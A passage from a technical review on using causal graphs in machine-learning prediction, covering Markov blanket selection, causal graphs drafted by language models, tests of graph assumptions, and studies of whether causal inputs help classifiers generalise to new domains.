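| LASSO | Linear, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero | 2% |

XGBoost and LASSO gained little because they already select inputs during training. Every model gained little when it had fewer than 200 inputs, and gained most when it had many inputs but few were in the Markov blanket.

Ordinary linear regression shows where the gain comes from. With p inputs that include the blanket, n training cases and noise variance σ², the expected squared error is

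σ² + σ² p/(n − p − 1)

With 1,000 cases, the mean squared error is 1.04σ² using a blanket of 40 inputs and 1.67σ² using the full set of 400, so the blanket reduces the root-mean-square error by 21%.

In practice, developers don't know the true blanket, so Wan and colleagues also trained the models on blankets estimated by Grow-Shrink, HITON-MB and GES. In the next table, precision is the share of selected inputs that belong to the true blanket, and recall is the share of the true blanket that the algorithm found. The last three columns show how often models had a lower error when trained on the estimated blanket than on all inputs.

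| Inputs | Algorithm | Precision | Recall | Ridge | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 0.84 | 0.69 | 48.6% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 0.76 | 0.43 | 10.5% | 5.0% | 25.3% |
| 40 | GES | 0.83 | 0.33 | 6.7% | 1.1% | 13.6% |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 0.57 | 0.75 | 98.9% | 37.4% | 77.9% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 0.82 | 0.49 | 58.0% | 1.1% | 55.8% |

Within its time limit, GES finished 9.4% of the tasks with 80 inputs and none of those with 100. The other two algorithms handled tasks with up to 200 inputs but not larger ones, where the true blanket helps most.

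At 200 inputs, ridge and XGBoost usually did better with the Grow-Shrink blanket than with the full set of inputs. Wan and colleagues' conclusion that estimated blankets rarely beat the full set is therefore too pessimistic for these two models, though it is true for TabPFN. Recall was higher on tasks with 200 or more inputs than on those with 100, perhaps because the larger tasks have much sparser graphs.

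Estimated blankets fail mainly because they leave out true members. When the team deliberately altered the true blanket, omitting a member did more harm than adding an outsider in every reported comparison. An outsider only adds one more weight to estimate. In the regression example with σ² = 1, this raises the squared error by about 0.001, and the increase shrinks as the data grow. Omitting a member removes information that more data cannot restore. If the remaining inputs cannot replace a part of the label with variance 0.05, the squared error rises by 0.05, as much as from adding more than 40 outsiders to the blanket of 40.

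Wan and colleagues estimate that TabPFN does better with a Markov blanket than with all the inputs only if the blanket's recall is above roughly 0.8, and none of the algorithms averaged that at any size. A developer who is unsure about an input is therefore usually better off keeping it, at least when no shift is expected. An extra input could do much more harm if its relation to the label changes between hospitals.

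SCM3K also provides direct evidence on co-parents, from a comparison of the full blanket with a set containing only the label's parents and children. Leaving out the co-parents reduced the advantage over using all inputs by 10.8 to 20.9 percentage points for TabPFN with 200 to 800 inputs, and by 9.9 to 17.0 points for ridge across all sizes. The tasks are artificial, and Wan and colleagues warn that results for classification may differ from those for predicting numbers.

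### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model can suggest causes, effects and arrows from the names of the variables alone. Researchers usually score its answers against published graphs, which may have been in its training data. Srivastava and colleagues tested for this with Asia, a small textbook graph of lung diseases. When they gave the language model a quarter of the variables and the arrows among them, it completed the rest without error, but it found none of the missing arrows in the larger Insurance graph.

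The researchers then collected four graphs published after the training data of the models they tested. In the same kind of test, most scores were close to zero. When the team asked a language model to produce a causal graph rather than reproduce one from memory, its F1 score was 0.93 on Asia but only 0.54 on the new Alzheimer's graph. F1 combines the precision and recall of the predicted arrows and is 1 for a perfect graph.

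Other tests also suggest that models have memorised Asia, but not that they memorise networks in general. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), GPT-5-nano reproduced Asia almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of four other networks. *DMCD* (2026) and *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) both conclude that memorisation does not explain their results. The second paper's method made no errors on Asia from variable names alone, but a model that had memorised the graph would do the same. The method made about 119 errors on Hailfinder, a much larger weather network. Remembered facts can still help someone draw a graph, but a high score on Asia is a poor predictor of how well a model will do on a new problem.

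Combining a language model with data usually works better than either alone. Srivastava and colleagues used the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line when tests indicate that its two variables are independent. They kept every arrow the language model had proposed, regardless of the test results.

In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used data to correct GPT-4o's choice of arrows. They asked GPT-4o about every possible arrow ten times and compared its graph with the one GES learned from the data. They kept the arrows that appeared in both graphs. Where the graphs differed, they scored each arrow by adding up its fit to the data, the result of a test for nonlinear dependence and the consistency of GPT-4o's answers.

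| Graph | Source | Data alone (PC or GES) | Language model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | Srivastava and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | Srivastava and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | Srivastava and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| COVID-19, complications | Srivastava and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cerebral palsy | Batool and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
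| Gait | Batool and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Coma | Batool and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Milk filtration | Batool and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Alzheimer's disease (another graph) | Batool and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The figures are F1 scores. GPT-4o did badly on gait, where GES was better on its own. Every method failed on the graph of COVID-19 complications, which has 63 variables. Batool and colleagues checked for memorisation by asking the models to list each data set's variables. GPT-4o named all 11 for a well-known set of protein measurements, so the team left that set out of its main results. It named four of the 11 for cerebral palsy and at most one for each of the team's other graphs in the table. GPT-4o could still have read about the relations between the variables. Newer language models may draw better graphs but may also have seen more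 of the benchmarks.

These scores cover all the arrows in a graph, so they don't measure how much of one label's blanket a model would miss. Batool and colleagues ran a more relevant test for classifiers by predicting lung cancer from the parents their method had identified in hospital records. The AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for the next-best graph. But the classifier flagged nearly everyone and had an accuracy of 57%, and the team did not compare it with one that used all the inputs.

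### Pretrained causal models

A newer approach trains a neural network on many artificial tables whose causal graphs are known. The network then predicts the graph for a new table in a single pass. *TabCausal* (2026) and *Arrow* (2026) present such models. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) introduces models that instead estimate the effects of treatments.

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with eleven other methods. The test data came from 1,200 simulated systems. Some were abstract, some were modelled on real processes such as wildfire smoke spreading into homes, and some were built around scientific formulas. The paper also used 13 real data sets with published graphs. The table gives average F1 scores for three of the pretrained models on data without interventions.

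| Model | Abstract systems | Realistic processes | Scientific formulas | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause was the best in all three kinds of simulation but the worst of these three methods on real data. This may be because the simulations resemble the artificial tables it was trained on. Li and colleagues emphasise this problem for all pretrained models. The published graphs for the real data may also contain mistakes. GIES, a relative of GES, needs no pretraining and scored 0.48, 0.55 and 0.47 in the simulations, better than most of the pretrained models.

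Pretrained models are fast. TabCausal needs about 0.2 seconds per graph once loaded and could finish within the time limit that stopped GES in SCM3K. But its F1 score fell from 0.56 with 10 variables to 0.36 with 100, so it would still be unreliable on tables with many variables.

Models trained only to predict may also learn something about causal structure. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) shows that a small added network can extract causal graphs from TabPFN's internal representations, and that it does this better than several traditional algorithms. But TabPFN's error in SCM3K fell by 12% when it received only the variables in the true blanket, so it does not make full use of the causal information. Wan and colleagues suggest training such models to predict the blanket along with the label, and penalizing them more for omitting a variable that belongs in the blanket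 than for including one that doesn't.

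## How can the assumed graph be tested, and what does a mistake cost?

A causal graph rules out certain correlations. If the data contain one of them, at least one of the graph's assumptions is wrong. The graph may still be wrong if the data contain none of them, because several graphs can rule out the same correlations.

### What the influenza graph rules out

In the graph A → Y → X ← C, each of the three missing arrows gives one test. The only path from allergy to exposure or influenza runs through the cough, a collider that closes it, so allergy should be independent of both. The only path from exposure to cough runs through influenza. Exposure and cough should therefore be independent among patients with the same influenza status. In symbols:

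A ⊥ C

Y ⊥ C

X ⊥ A | Y

The graph also implies combined versions of these, such as that allergy and influenza are unrelated at each level of exposure.

As an example of the third test, suppose that 20% of patients are close contacts of an infected person, and that influenza affects 30% of them and 10% of the others. One patient in ten has an allergy. If the graph is right, 11.5% of uninfected patients cough, whether or not they are close contacts. But close contacts may also catch colds. If colds raise the cough rate among uninfected close contacts without an allergy from 5% to 15%, then 20.5% of all uninfected close contacts would cough. Comparing about 260 uninfected close contacts with the same number of other uninfected patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A developer who missed it and fitted one cough rate to both groups would give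 a coughing close contact without an allergy an influenza probability of 0.84 instead of 0.70.

All three tests need patients with and without a cough. In records from a clinic that sees only coughing patients, explaining away would lead a developer to reject a correct graph.

### Mistaking an effect for a co-parent

Suppose that staff tick "allergy" whenever a patient has a runny nose. The entry is then an effect of influenza, and appears for 50% of patients with influenza and 10% of the others. The cough probabilities are the same as before. At the lower level of exposure, the products for a coughing patient with this entry are

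influenza: 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.0475

no influenza: 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.063

and the probability of influenza is 0.0475/0.1105 = 0.43. A classifier that treats the entry as a co-parent leaves out the factors 0.5 and 0.1, and returns 0.13. Out of 1,000 patients, about 110 cough and have the entry. Some 48 of them have influenza, but the classifier predicts 14. For coughing patients without the entry it errs in the other direction, with 0.64 instead of 0.50.

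| Use of the "allergy" entry | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As an effect of influenza (correct) | 0.059 |
| Not used | 0.060 |
| As a co-parent | 0.071 |
| Neither the entry nor the cough used | 0.090 |

Using an input in the wrong role is worse than ignoring it. Extra inputs did little harm in SCM3K, but those models were free to learn how to use each input. A classifier built from p(y|a) and p(x|y,c) must use each input in the role the graph assigns, which is also why deep CAMA became less robust when several children and co-parents were swapped.

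The test of Y ⊥ C would usually reveal this mistake with only 150 patients. A weaker dependence is harder to detect, but ignoring it also causes a smaller error. If the entry appeared for 12% of patients with influenza and 10% of the others, a developer would need about 21,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the dependence, and the correct probability would be 0.15 instead of 0.13.

A developer could also find the mistake without testing the graph, by checking how many coughing patients with the entry have influenza. This check is sensible for any classifier, but it can reveal only errors that affect predictions on the current data.

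### Conditioning on a continuous variable

The three tests are fairly easy because they condition either on nothing or on a yes-or-no label. For X ⊥ A | Y, one can test whether exposure and cough are independent among patients with influenza, do the same for those without it, and combine the results. Other graphs can be harder to test because they require conditioning on a variable with many values. For example, if allergic people avoided crowds, allergy and influenza would be independent only among patients with equal exposure, which a clinic might measure in hours of contact.

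*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test can work for continuous variables without further assumptions. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the independence holds, its chance of detecting any given dependence is also at most 5%, however large the sample. Roughly, this is because a continuous variable could contain any amount of information in its later decimal places, so data with a real dependence can look just like data in which those decimals explain the whole correlation. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also distinguishes discrete variables, for which valid tests exist, from continuous ones.

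A developer therefore has to assume something about the data. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the usual assumptions, which include a known family of models, a known distribution for one variable given the conditioning variable, and relations that change smoothly. Shah and Peters' own test uses regression to predict each of the two variables from the conditioning variable, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. It is valid in large samples if the regressions are accurate enough, but it can miss a dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

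*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular test that measures dependence with kernels, functions that score how similar two cases are. It finds that regression errors play a key role in the test's false alarms. It also finds that the test needs a suitable kernel for the conditioning variable to have good power, but such a kernel tends to raise the false-alarm rate.

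### Comparison with relabelled graphs

Even valid tests produce false alarms. Three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one. A large graph can imply thousands of independences, so a developer has to decide how many failed tests are acceptable.

Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, compare the graph with copies of itself in which the variables have randomly swapped places. Every copy has the same shape and implies equally many independences, but about different variables. The p-value is the share of copies that fail no more tests than the original does. The team applied this to three data sets with graphs that experts broadly accept or that follow from how the system works:

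| Data | Variables | Implied independences that failed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins in human immune cells | 11 | 8% | 0.03 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 6 | 50% | Below 0.01 |
| Services in a cloud application | 39 | 22% | Below 0.01 |

All three graphs failed more than the 5% of tests expected from false alarms, but all were significantly better than their relabelled copies. Hidden confounders, unreliable tests and wrong arrows could each explain the failures, and the p-value doesn't show which did.

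The team also simulated experts who knew the arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On the real data, experts who knew 80% of the variables or fewer produced graphs that were not significantly better than random on average.

Eulig and colleagues call a graph "falsified" if it does not beat its copies. This is an unusual use of a significance test, because a lack of data counts against the graph. In their simulations, the correct graph failed on average only when it was small and there were ten cases. A graph that passes is "corroborated (but not verified)". Passing is weaker evidence if an algorithm found the graph in the same data, since the algorithm may have selected it for fitting the same independences.

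The influenza graph is almost too small for this method. Its four variables can be arranged in only 24 ways, including the original, and only the original arrangement implies the right independences. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/24, or 0.042. The graph can pass at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and it would fail at the 5% level too if even one rearranged copy tied with it.

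### Graphs that data cannot distinguish

None of these tests can show whether exposure is a cause or an effect of influenza. As the previous section noted, the graph A ← Y → X ← C implies the same independences as the original. It also fits any data equally well, because

p(a) p(y|a) = p(y) p(a|y)

With the figures above, 14% of all patients have influenza. One can describe the data by saying that influenza affects 30% of close contacts and 10% of other patients, or that 43% of patients with influenza report close contact, compared with 16% of those without influenza. Both descriptions give the same table of patients.

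The direction of the arrow matters once conditions change. Patients who feel ill may search their memories harder for a contact, in which case influenza affects the recorded exposure. If the share of patients with influenza then rose to 40% and reporting habits stayed the same, the probability of influenza after a reported contact would rise from 0.30 to 0.64, but a classifier built on A → Y would still use 0.30.

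Two acyclic graphs imply the same independences if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose parents have no arrow between them. The arrows into the cough are testable because reversing either one would remove the collider, and the graph would then imply that allergy and influenza are correlated among all patients.

Hidden common causes can be just as hard to detect. Crowded housing that raises both exposure and susceptibility to influenza would leave all three independences intact. Effects can also cancel out. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* describes a variable that affects another both directly and through a third, with the two effects exactly opposite, so the variables look independent although one causes the other. If allergic people caught influenza more easily but avoided crowds, the test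 of Y ⊥ C might find no dependence. The test of A ⊥ C could still reveal the mistake, which is a reason to run all three tests.

### Comparing environments

Data from a second environment can settle the direction of an arrow. Suppose another clinic serves an area with an outbreak, where 80% of patients are close contacts. Influenza affects 26% of its patients, but the rates are again 30% among close contacts and 10% among the others. If exposure causes influenza, only p(a) has changed. If influenza caused the recorded exposure, p(y) must have risen from 14% to 26%, and the share reporting contact must have risen from 43% to 92% among infected patients and from 16% to 76% among the others. These changes would be very unlikely to leave p(y|a) exactly as it was.

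Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning into a test, known as invariant causal prediction:

1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the label's distribution given those inputs is the same in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Report the inputs that belong to every remaining subset.

In the example, the subsets that pass are exactly those that include exposure. Exposure is the only input they all share, so the method reports it as a parent.

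If each test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported input is a parent. This is because the set of true parents passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, no input outside that set can belong to every subset that passes. For a numerical label, one version of the method fits a single linear regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of the errors between environments. For a yes-or-no label, it can use logistic regression and compare the mean errors.

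The method often finds only some of the parents, or none. If the clinics differed only in how common allergies are, influenza would be equally common in both, so the empty set would pass and the method would find no parents. It would also find none with only one environment. Peters and colleagues suggest that a developer can then split the data by a variable that the label does not affect, such as the patient's postcode. This works only if the variable carries no further information about influenza once the parents are known.

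The test assumes that the environment does not affect the label directly. If one hospital vaccinates its patients and nobody records it, p(y|a) differs between hospitals, and even the true parents should fail the test. When every subset fails, the developer learns that an assumption is wrong, but not which one.

With few patients, the test is weak, and a subset that is not invariant may pass. Invariant causal prediction then reports fewer inputs, which is safe. But a developer who wants one stable subset for a classifier may choose the wrong one, as often happened in the aspirin simulations described earlier.

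### Experiments and rare events

An experiment can test an arrow more directly. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) analyses when an experiment refutes a graph. In one of its example graphs, extra caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades once their course load is fixed. If changing the caffeine while holding the course load fixed changes a grade, the graph is wrong. In the influenza graph, an antihistamine should reduce coughing among allergic patients without making influenza rarer. If exposure is a cause, reducing contact in randomly chosen schools should make influenza rarer, but a questionnaire that helps patients remember more contacts should not affect how common it is.

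Where experiments are impossible, a rare event can sometimes replace them. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. They score an unusual value by the negative natural logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme. Suppose that a server fault slows down a database, which in turn slows down a website. The database's delay has a score of 10, which makes it about a 1-in-22,000 event. If the two delays follow a linear model with normally distributed noise and a correlation of 0.7, the website's score is typically at most 0.7² = 0.49 times the database's, or 4.9. A score of 4.9 corresponds to about a 1-in-130 event. If the graph had the arrow reversed, the website's 1-in-130 delay would have caused the database's 1-in-22,000 delay, and the chance of that is normally no more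 than about e^−5.1, or 0.6%.

This test can therefore detect a reversed arrow, which the independence tests could not do for exposure and influenza. It needs data from normal operation and a single case of the rare event. The developer must know which variable the fault hit first, or at least the maximum number of variables it could have hit directly. The team offers several ways to combine the scores of the other variables. The sum works best when many arrows are wrong and the outlier is moderate, and the maximum when one score stands out.

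Orchard and colleagues tested the common assumption that delays in cloud software spread in the opposite direction to the requests between services. The graph based on this assumption was better than random by Eulig and colleagues' method, but the outlier tests rejected it more often than false alarms would explain, and for almost every anomaly when traffic was high. The versions of the outlier tests that Orchard and colleagues used assume at most one path between any two variables, so some of these rejections may have occurred because that assumption was false. The tests did not reject more often than expected on measurements from a laboratory device with a well-understood graph.

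The same experiments suggest that comparing a graph with a search algorithm's output is a poor way to test it. The team also tried rejecting any graph that implied different independences from the one found by the search algorithm GRaSP. On artificial data, this rejected nearly all graphs, including the correct ones.

### Negative controls

A negative control can help detect a hidden confounder such as crowded housing. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) in *Negative controls and how to use them*, a negative-control outcome must not be affected by the exposure, but it must share the suspected confounders with the real outcome. A negative-control exposure must have no effect on the outcome, but it must share the confounders of the real exposure.

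Household accidents might serve as a control outcome for the influenza graph. Contact with an infected person does not cause them, but crowded housing might. If exposed patients also have more accidents than other patients, crowding may explain part of the correlation between exposure and influenza. That would be a reason to doubt that p(y|a) will stay the same when the pattern of exposure changes.

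*Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) describes two control exposures used in research. Studies of a mother's exposure during pregnancy can use the father's exposure as a control, because it shares much of the same family background. Studies of air pollution can use future pollution, which cannot affect present health.

*Negative controls* warns that an association with the control can come from selection or measurement error instead of confounding, and that opposing biases can cancel out and leave no association. In the influenza example, people who go to the doctor readily might have more recorded contacts and more recorded accidents, whatever their housing. Bots and colleagues describe an alternative that uses many controls to estimate how large spurious associations usually are, then compares the association under study with that distribution.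 The original study used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another.

### Sensitivity analysis

Some assumptions cannot be tested with the available data. A sensitivity analysis varies such an assumption over a plausible range and shows when the conclusion would change.

Suppose that 60% of close contacts in the training data live in crowded homes, which nobody recorded. In a new outbreak that spreads through schools, only 20% do. Crowding multiplies the risk of influenza by an unknown factor r but does not affect coughing. The overall rate among close contacts was 0.30 in training, so in the new setting it is

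0.30 × (1 + 0.2(r − 1)) / (1 + 0.6(r − 1))

| Factor r | Influenza, close contact | With a cough, no allergy | With a cough and an allergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

If the clinic gives a laboratory test to everyone with a probability above 0.25, the hidden confounder never changes the decision for patients without an allergy, and changes it for patients with one only when r exceeds about 2.8. The developer can ask experts whether crowding could have such a large effect, which is easier to answer than whether any hidden confounder exists.

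A negative control can narrow the range. Bots and colleagues describe one method in which the analyst tries different values for the exposure's effect, removes each from the outcome and looks for the value at which the control outcome is no longer related to the exposure. The gap between this value and the uncorrected estimate measures the hidden confounding. The method assumes that the exposure has the same effect on everyone.

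### Choosing between graphs during training

A developer who cannot settle on one graph could use the training data to choose. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) proposes SaCRL, a method that selects one of three candidate graphs while training a classifier. Each candidate requires a different independence between the environment E, the label Y and the features f(X) that the network extracts. Here X is the whole input, not only the effects of the label.

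| Candidate graph | Required independence |
|---|---|
| The label causes the input | f(X) ⊥ E \| Y |
| The input causes the label, and a hidden variable affects the input | Y ⊥ E \| f(X) |
| Parts of the input are causes and effects of the label, and a hidden variable affects both the label and its effects | f(X) ⊥ E |

Different graphs lead to different constraints, and SaCRL uses a kernel measure of dependence to measure how far the current features violate each one. It then adds a penalty in which each violation V has a weight proportional to exp(−βV), so the graph with the smallest violation has the most influence. As β grows during training, one graph usually comes to dominate. The argument is that useful features can satisfy the constraint of the true graph, but can satisfy a wrong one only by discarding information about the label.

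This worked fairly well on artificial data from the three graphs. SaCRL chose the right graph in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 cases and at least 95% with 5,000. It needed enough environments to do this. For the second graph with 2,000 cases, it succeeded in 89% of runs with three environments but 71.5% with two.

Behnam and Wang also tested it on Colored MNIST, where the classifier must separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test cases. The label causes the image, so the first graph is correct.

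| Method | Constraint | Test accuracy (%), with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 27.2 ± 11.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | Second graph (wrong) | 21.3 ± 13.2 |
| CIRCE | First graph (correct) | 10.3 ± 0.5 |
| SaCRL | Chosen during training | 45.2 ± 10.0 |

SaCRL chose the correct graph in 92% of runs and had the highest accuracy. But with two classes of similar size, guessing would be right about half the time, so even SaCRL still relied on colour. Its developers also tuned the strength of its penalty on the test environment, which would be impossible in real use.

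The wrong graph's constraint did worse than no constraint, as Behnam and Wang expected, but the six-point gap is small compared with the variation between runs. CIRCE, which enforces the correct constraint throughout training, did worst, scoring 10.3%, almost exactly what a classifier would score by looking only at colour. Behnam and Wang say its fixed penalty could not overcome the colour shortcut within the training budget. If so, choosing the right graph was not enough here, and how a method enforces the constraint mattered at least as much.

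SaCRL may also help for reasons other than finding the right graph. In another artificial test, the input and the label affected each other, so none of the three graphs was correct. SaCRL gave the first two graphs almost equal weight and still reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for standard training.

On the PACS images, SaCRL chose the first graph when the test images were paintings or sketches and the second when they were photographs or cartoons. None of the three constraints held exactly in any of these cases. The causal relation between an object and its picture seems unlikely to depend on which style the developers set aside for testing, so SaCRL's choice probably shows only which constraint fits the training data best. With a fixed pretrained network, SaCRL raised average accuracy on PACS from 62.2% to 64.3%. When the team retrained the whole network and tested it on photographs,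 SaCRL scored 95.0% and standard training 95.1%.

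## Do causal inputs improve accuracy on real data from new domains?

In theory, a classifier that uses only the label's parents has the lowest worst-case error if the label's mechanism stays the same and everything else may change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether such classifiers also do better on real data. They trained classifiers for 16 prediction tasks on some domains (their word for environments) and measured accuracy in others. In every task, using all the available inputs gave the best accuracy in both the old and new domains, within the margin of error.

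### Sixteen tasks with sorted inputs

The tasks ask, for example, whether a person has diabetes, is unemployed or will die in hospital. Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs with the help of published research and a medical practitioner:

- A causal input almost certainly affects the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- An arguably causal input either meets that standard, affects the label but may also respond to it, or plausibly affects it.
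- An anti-causal input is almost certainly an effect of the label, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.

For diabetes, the domains were racial groups, and the causal inputs were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking were only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain and people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attacks and strokes were anti-causal. Health insurance was also anti-causal, since the cost of treatment encourages patients to get insured.

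| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

The arguably causal inputs include the causal ones. For each set of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained tree ensembles, neural networks and several methods designed for distribution shifts. They tried 50 settings per method and kept the one with the best accuracy on validation data from the training domains. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

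Classifiers that used only the causal inputs often learned very little. In seven of the 16 tasks, they gave nearly everyone the more common label. Classifiers that used the arguably causal inputs did better in both old and new domains.

The causal inputs did not make accuracy steadier across domains either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less from old to new domains with all inputs than with causal ones. The drop was smaller with causal inputs only in the task of predicting death in hospital, where the classifier chose the more common label. In 15 tasks, the drop with all inputs was indistinguishable from the drop with the arguably causal ones.

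In all five tasks that had anti-causal inputs, adding them to the causal or arguably causal inputs raised accuracy in new domains. Classifiers given only anti-causal inputs were no more accurate in the training domains than always predicting the more common label, and in two of the five tasks their accuracy in the new domains was extremely low.

Accuracy can behave this way when a label is rare, although Nastl and Hardt call it astounding. An input changes accuracy only if it moves some probabilities past 50%. Suppose that 10% of people have a disease, that 30% of people with a certain risk factor have it, and that a symptom multiplies the odds by four. The symptom alone raises the probability to 31%, so a classifier that uses only one of the inputs predicts "no" for everyone. For people with both the risk factor and the symptom, the probability is 63%, so a classifier that uses both inputs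 predicts "yes".

None of the five causal training methods tested beat ordinary methods that used the arguably causal inputs. The best known, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain. Eight tasks had enough training domains to test the five methods, whose accuracy was typically between that of the causal set and that of the arguably causal set.

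Algorithms that search for causes in the data rarely found any. Invariant causal prediction returned parents in one of six tasks, the PC algorithm in four of 14, and FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden confounders, in one of 14. For unemployment, PC selected occupation and weeks worked in the past year, though weeks worked is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause. The arguably causal inputs did better than every set these algorithms found.

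Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few sorting mistakes could explain the results. They removed causal inputs one at a time, added single inputs to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the better subsets lacked the input recording which skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so this exception does not favour causal inputs.

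### What the comparison leaves out

The study compares sets of inputs, but its sorting has no category for co-parents. For example, a family history of high blood pressure would be a co-parent of diabetes, because diabetes also raises blood pressure. Co-parents could still be in the full set, where standard training could use them like any other input. None of the classifiers combined p(y|a) with p(x|y,c), so the results don't show whether that design would do better or worse than standard training.

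Nastl and Hardt also did not test the stable blanket, because they added or left out the anti-causal inputs as a group. Their 500 random subsets are a weak substitute, since 25 inputs have more than 33 million subsets.

The theory also concerns the worst possible shift, while each task tests a shift that did occur. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and dispute only how often its assumptions hold. They suggest that one reason using all inputs works so well may be that the domains are reweighted versions of one another, so the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest in the others. When the label is partly random, this explanation requires the weights to depend only on the inputs. In the influenza graph, it would cover a change in p(a) or p(c), but not one in p(x|y,c).

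### Were the causal inputs complete and stable?

One reply is that the causal sets left out too many parents. Four inputs can't include every cause of diabetes, so the guarantee for parents may not apply. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026), in *When Shifts Happen*, attribute the success of larger sets to such hidden causes, for which the extra inputs can act as proxies. They report accuracy in per cent for five methods with Nastl and Hardt's three kinds of input set:

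| Method | New domains: causal | New domains: arguably causal | New domains: all | Training domains: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 85.2 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 83.6 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 78.4 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 71.2 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 |

GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the highest error, and VREx penalises differences in error between domains. The arguably causal inputs did slightly better than all inputs with three of the methods, so only the strict causal sets had the large deficit. Those sets may have been missing parents, but this result does not prove it, because an added input could help as either a cause or an effect. Obesity, for instance, can be both a cause and an effect of diabetes.

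Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, question whether the causal inputs were stable. They looked at income, public health insurance and voting, three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full sets. Nastl and Hardt had plotted how much each input's relation to the label differed between domains. Many of the inputs with the largest differences were ones Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income data. For many non-causal inputs, the relation to the label hardly differed.

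Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the sorting was wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders. A third possible explanation is that the plots rate each input separately, and one parent alone need not have a stable relation to the label. In the earlier example of two towns with different levels of immunity, exposure would look unstable in such a plot even if the records included immunity, and exposure and immunity together predicted influenza equally well in both towns. A proper test of the reply would check all the parents together.

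To show when causal inputs should win, Machlanski and colleagues ran a small simulation. With one non-causal input R, it has the form

Y = A + sR + noise

where s is 1 in training and either 1 or −1 in testing. If A, R and the noise are independent with variance 1, the mean squared errors are:

| Value of s in the new domain | A alone | A and R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
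| −1 | 2 | 5 |

Dropping R helps only if the relation between R and the label loses more than half its strength. However, R appears in the equation that produces the label, so R is also a parent if that equation is read as a mechanism. The simulation therefore shows that stable inputs are useful, whether or not they are causes.

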